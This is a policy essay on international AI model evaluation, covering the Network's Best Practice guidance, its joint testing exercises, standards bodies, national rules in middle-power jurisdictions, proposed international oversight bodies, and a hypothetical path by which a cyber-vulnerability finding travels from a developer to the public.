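In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first joint guidance, *Best Practice*. It is for third-party evaluators and covers automated tests, including those that another language model marks. *Best Practice* assumes that evaluators will use existing tests instead of writing their own. It advises them to decide why they are testing, then define what they want to measure, and then check that the test measures it.

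The advice on comparability is probably the most useful part for governments that want to share results. The Network treats getting answers from a model and marking them as separate steps. Marking should always follow the same criteria, but prompts and settings can sometimes differ. For example, if the Japanese and British institutes want to know the most that two models can do, identical prompts might handicap one of them, so each model should get prompts that suit it. The institutes should also record every change to the prompts and its effect on the results, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

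The guidance leaves out a lot:

- tests of AI agents, although some of the advice applies to them
- tests of safeguards, including red-teaming
- propensity tests
- human uplift studies and assessments of expert-level skills
- the interpretation of results

The omitted methods produced the most important evidence for classifying Astra and Opus 5.5, so an evaluator could follow the guidance fully and still contribute little to either decision. The Network chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them. AISI reports that the members will focus particularly on agents in their next guidance.

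The lack of advice on interpretation could cause the most trouble between countries. Two institutes could run the same virology test, get the same score and disagree about whether it is alarming. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, chose different thresholds for one such test. France's institute recommends specifying in advance which decision a test will inform, who will make it and which results would change it. This is good advice, but a test designed this way for a decision in France may not inform a different decision in Kenya.

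### Who ran the joint tests

The Network's members have also tried testing models together. The three published exercises were a pilot in November 2024, a second on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a third on AI agents in July 2025. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to work out what each member had done.

In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. For example, in the multilingual part of the second exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for marking the answers. Kenya marked and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In the third exercise, Kenya took a bigger role by writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But the reports credit a lead institute with running those tasks, and its tools scored them. The reports do not show Kenya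 running a model in any exercise.

Canada has no record of running a model either, so national income can't fully explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues add that members may have agreed to specialise, and that the reports may leave out some of their work. Still, a country that only writes tasks or marks answers has to trust someone else with the rest of the test, even if it chose that role.

The automated scoring in the third exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No institute from India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, took part. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scoring. The records cannot show that this division of work caused the errors. In later guidance, the Network advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. This should help if they do it separately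 for each language.

### Standards, a scientific panel and talks with China

Several other international efforts could supply parts of the chain. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) jointly write technical standards, including some for AI. NIST, the American standards agency, is trying to speed this up by writing "zero drafts", early texts for standards committees to work from.

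An ISO/IEC standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. EU law can give a standard more force by presuming that a developer who follows it complies with the legal requirements it covers. The EU must have officially adopted the standard for this purpose, and according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. Following the EU's code of practice does not create the same presumption.

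*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* is a blog post on the AI policy website of the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. According to its disclaimer, the post does not necessarily reflect the OECD's official views. The five steps are to balance common tests with local needs, test throughout a system's life, train qualified examiners and communicate results well, adapt tests to different companies and uses, and develop tests with input from around the world.

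The roadmap rightly says that countries could cooperate by using the same tests, even if the tests are compulsory in one country and voluntary in another. Developers would then have less duplicate work. But the roadmap also says evaluations should preserve companies' proprietary information, and it does not explain how to stop a developer from using secrecy to hide a bad result.

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise existing research in reports that inform governments without prescribing policy. The panel might help governments agree on what the evidence shows, but it has no inspectors.

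The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, Reuters reported, and the American government also announced a channel for AI incidents. A warning through the channel could be valuable because the two countries have no testing system in common. But the talks give neither government a right to examine the other's models.

| Effort | What it produces | Can it test models? | Can it compel a developer? |
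|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Guidance and joint tests | Yes, through members that have access | No |
| ISO/IEC | Voluntary standards | No | Only if a law or contract adopts the standard |
| OECD website's roadmap | Suggestions | No | No |
| UN scientific panel | Summaries of research | No | No |
| US–China dialogue | Talks and warnings of incidents | No | No |

The European AI Office, a member of the Network, can compel developers to cooperate under EU law, but the other members cannot use that power.

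### The plan to test once and share the result

In February 2025, the American institute picked Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services, as an outside evaluator. The two planned to develop tests together. A developer could then have its model tested once and, if it wished, share the results with institutes in the Network. This would have spared developers from repeating similar tests in several countries and given small institutes evidence they could not afford to produce.

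The plan had two weaknesses. Sharing was voluntary, so a developer could withhold a bad result. Scale also did business with AI developers, and in June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company, so a foreign institute would have had to rely on a tester nearly half owned by a developer.

The plan seems to have achieved little. The American institute changed its name and priorities in the same month as Meta's investment. The Network's own members led the testing in all its published exercises, and AISI's account of the Network's 2026 meeting in Seoul mentions no arrangement for sharing Scale's results. Scale may have done useful work for the American government in private, but that would not help the foreign institutes the plan was supposed to serve.

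Smaller arrangements have made more progress. The roadmap reports that South Korea and Singapore recently completed joint tests of whether AI agents leak data. A two-country test for one problem is much less ambitious than a worldwide certificate, but it at least lets each country see how the other's tests work.

### Countries that depend on models they cannot inspect

Most countries have no frontier developer. In August 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* surveyed the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It calls them middle powers because they have some influence over how people use AI but must govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

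Sixteen of the twenty have provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, 136 in all. Only six of those provisions are in binding law. Four of the six require someone to carry out a check, and just two of these reach the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. (The survey's abstract mentions only the EU, but its detailed findings include South Korea.)

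Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's has the power to act on its findings. Most provisions that call for a test do not set a failing score. Officials would find it hard to use a foreign result under such a provision, because they would have to decide what counts as failure after seeing the result.

Much of the information never reaches a government. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing systemic risk require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions impose no duty of their own to report serious incidents. The ten include France and Germany, where EU law imposes that duty.

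Even the EU and South Korea, the two jurisdictions with binding duties on developers, use different criteria to decide which duties apply to a model. South Korea sets its training threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's, and adds two conditions on how advanced the model is and how severe its effects could be. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore normally face the EU's strictest duties but fall outside South Korea's category. South Korean officials could still read the results of an EU test of that model, but their own rules might give them no reason to request them.

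The survey covers written rules, so it can't show how well they work. It also excludes defence and national security, where governments may have secret agreements with developers. Written rules can also understate the pressure on companies. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

The survey describes a disagreement about whether EU testing protects people elsewhere, given that developers usually sell the same model around the world. One view is that a developer can give European customers detailed safety documents and everyone else the minimum, because documents are cheap compared with building a model. The other is that the EU's code affects the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much. Both views could be right, in which case users in Brazil, for example, would get a safer model but not the evidence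 that it was safer.

Governments have some power as customers. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI calls for checks before release and after a major update. The guideline binds only companies that sell to the Japanese government. But if the governments of several large economies asked for the same evidence, developers would have a good reason to produce it once for all of them.

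Access is a bigger problem for countries that want to run their own tests. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues published a framework that separates control over an evaluation's design from control over its infrastructure. The designers choose which harms to test for and how to score the results. Whoever controls the infrastructure provides the computing power, data, money and access to models, and can often take them away.

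Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects. Only two had high independence, and in both the African teams controlled the design and the infrastructure. Researchers who led the design but relied on others for infrastructure achieved only partial independence. This result is partly a matter of definition, since the framework counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, but relying on others for infrastructure also causes practical problems. The team behind IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, depended on five short-term sources of computing support, each with its own application.

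None of the twelve projects documents access to a model before its release or to the internal workings of a proprietary model. Their results therefore came too late to influence the models' release. More free computing credits would let such teams run more tests but would not give them access before release.

### Three designs for an international system

Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted an organisation that would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, describe how it could work:

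1. A developer applies to the consortium before training a new model.
2. The consortium decides whether the model is likely to advance the frontier, mainly from the amount of computing power its training will need.
3. If so, the consortium assigns evaluators that it has accredited for particular risks, such as biological weapons or hacking.
4. Each evaluator writes a report and recommends approving or rejecting the model.
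5. If an evaluator discovers an unexpected danger, the consortium quickly tells other evaluators and developers, who might pause work on similar models.

The consortium would issue only a few certificates for each risk, so evaluators would have to compete for them by doing good work. It might also set the prices. These rules could keep evaluators from competing to be the most lenient, but they would give the consortium a lot of power over a small profession. An evaluator might be as reluctant to offend the consortium as it is now to offend a developer.

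Developers would be members of the consortium, which would give it access to their knowledge but could also let them capture it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that members with a conflict of interest could take part without helping to make decisions. They warn that the consortium could still become a lobbying group or set standards that nobody enforces. It could also come to represent mainly Western countries.

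A more basic weakness is that a model can harm a country that never approved it. If a foreign government lets a farmer falsely label a vegetable as organic, other countries can refuse to import it, but they can't so easily keep out a cyberattack by an AI model. The consortium would therefore need the cooperation of nearly every country with a frontier developer.

Under the second design, an international AI body would certify governments instead of companies. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed it in 2023, using the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as one of their models. ICAO's auditors check whether its member countries can oversee aviation properly. The AI body would check how well countries oversee their developers, and only countries that met its standards would keep full access to the international AI market.

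This design is attractive because international inspectors would not need to enter every company or see its secrets, and because losing access to foreign markets is a serious punishment. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that it depends on countries first agreeing on standards and provides no way for them to do so. Oversight that looks good on paper can also miss a dangerous product. For example, an international inspector would probably have approved of the American aviation regulator before the 737 MAX crashes.

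It might also be hard to punish a country for failing an inspection. If the United States failed, other countries would have to give up some of the best models in the world or ignore their own rule. Small countries would be much easier to punish, but they pose less of the risk.

The heads of two leading developers have suggested a stronger international body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman and two colleagues proposed one that would set safety standards for the most capable systems, inspect them, require audits and restrict their use. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has called for one that would watch for unsafe projects, alongside an international research centre.

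Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that IAEA inspectors examine very sensitive technology in heavily protected facilities, so secrecy is a poor excuse for refusing outside evaluation of AI. The comparison is limited because AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure a dangerous ability, whereas nuclear inspectors can count and measure uranium. Governments would also have to grant AI inspectors their powers by treaty. Because the proposals for an international AI body come from companies it would inspect, governments would need to make sure that those companies did not write its standards.

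The designs address different weaknesses in the chain. A consortium would help most with accrediting and assigning evaluators. A scheme for certifying countries would create a consequence for weak oversight, while international inspectors would have the best access to evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that their consortium might have to start with a small trial involving a few evaluators and at least one willing developer. A few institutes could do something similar now by agreeing to recognise each other's results on one test of one named model version.

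### Who decides what counts as safe

Even an accurate test can lack political legitimacy. Someone has to choose which dangers to look for and how much risk to accept, and those choices affect people who had no part in them. For example, a Kenyan who loses money to an AI-assisted fraud cannot vote out the British minister responsible for the AI Security Institute or the board of OpenAI.

Adan and colleagues argue that countries will regard evaluation results as legitimate only if they help design the evaluations. In the Network's third exercise, Kenya added tasks about fraud and phishing, which brought local dangers into the test, but it did not decide how to score those tasks. The researchers recommend that each participant lead work on at least one kind of harm, including the scoring, and get direct access to the models. They also recommend that participants be free to publish separately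 and to keep using the test material they helped create.

There are good arguments against involving every country in every decision. Broad negotiations are slow, and sharing details of a dangerous capability with two hundred governments would make a leak almost certain. Some governments might also try to define safety as political obedience. China already requires security assessments that check for politically forbidden material. A shared standard that gave every member what it wanted might therefore be worse than several separate ones.

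These objections apply much more to some decisions than to others. Countries can discuss which risks matter to them without seeing any secrets. A small technical group can then design and run the more hazardous tests. Each government can decide for itself how to respond to the results, so none has to accept another country's idea of tolerable risk. This would give Kenya real influence without sharing instructions for a cyberattack with every member.

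Money could still buy influence over the choice of risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where richer members pay more but each country has one vote. Some large contributors have tried to use their money to gain more influence, mostly without success. An AI body could copy this rule, but the United States would have a source of power that no CERN member has, because its companies own many of the models.

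### One finding from developer to public

Many different people can stop a warning, as a hypothetical example shows. An American developer is about to release a model that can break into a type of mobile payment software used in Kenya and Tanzania. Few Americans use such services, so the model's American testers did not prioritize them.

A developer's staff can see the model, its test records and their own messages about it. Suppose one engineer gets an attack to work during an informal experiment, and managers leave it out of the safety report because it was not part of the official tests. This lets them suppress the finding without lying. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to log every successful attack on a realistic target, including in informal work, and to show the log to outside evaluators. Fines for missing entries and protection for employees who report them would make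 the rule harder to evade.

The evaluator sees the log and gets a version of the model without safeguards. It repeats the attack ten times, and the model succeeds four times. The developer could claim that the finding is a trade secret, or the evaluator could play it down to keep a good client. To prevent either, the law could require evaluators to send serious findings directly to the national institute, regardless of their contracts.

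The national institute receives the full report and makes ten attempts of its own, but only one succeeds. The developer argues that the original finding was wrong, but according to Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 30% of the time even if the true success rate were the same in both tests. The institute should therefore treat the attack as real and run more attempts to find out how often it works.

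Officials above the institute now know everything that matters about the flaw, and they might delay a warning to protect an American company or to let an intelligence agency use the flaw. A treaty or agreement could require the institute to warn every affected country within, say, seven days. Officials who wanted longer would have to give written reasons to a reviewer outside the institute and the intelligence services.

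Kenya's institute would learn which software is at risk, which version of the model was tested, how often the attack worked and how to reduce the danger, but it would not receive the attack itself. If it doubted the result, it could ask an evaluator that both countries trust to repeat the test through a secure connection. Kenyan officials could withhold the warning, perhaps to protect a large payment company, so the agreement should require them to alert the companies that run the software.

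Tanzania is not in the Network, so it would receive no warnings if they went only to members, even though its people face the same danger. The duty to warn should therefore depend on who uses the vulnerable software rather than on Network membership.

The public should learn about the finding once the payment companies have had time to fix the flaw. It needs to know what the model could do, which versions were affected, how sure the evaluators are and what kinds of detail they have withheld. Each organisation that already knows has some reason to keep postponing the announcement. An automatic publication date, such as 90 days after the first warning, would require anyone who wanted a delay to justify it. An independent reviewer could extend the period if the flaw was still open, but would have to announce the extension publicly.

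If each of the four handovers, from the developer to the evaluator and so on to the public, has a 90% chance of working, the finding has only about a 66% chance of reaching the public (0.9⁴ = 0.656). A second evaluator reporting to a different government would improve the odds. If the developer also sells in the EU, the AI Office could fill that role by appointing experts who see the same log, provided an agreement allowed it to warn Kenya.

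If the two routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 83%. It can't rise above 90%, however many foreign institutes take part, because every route depends on the developer's log.
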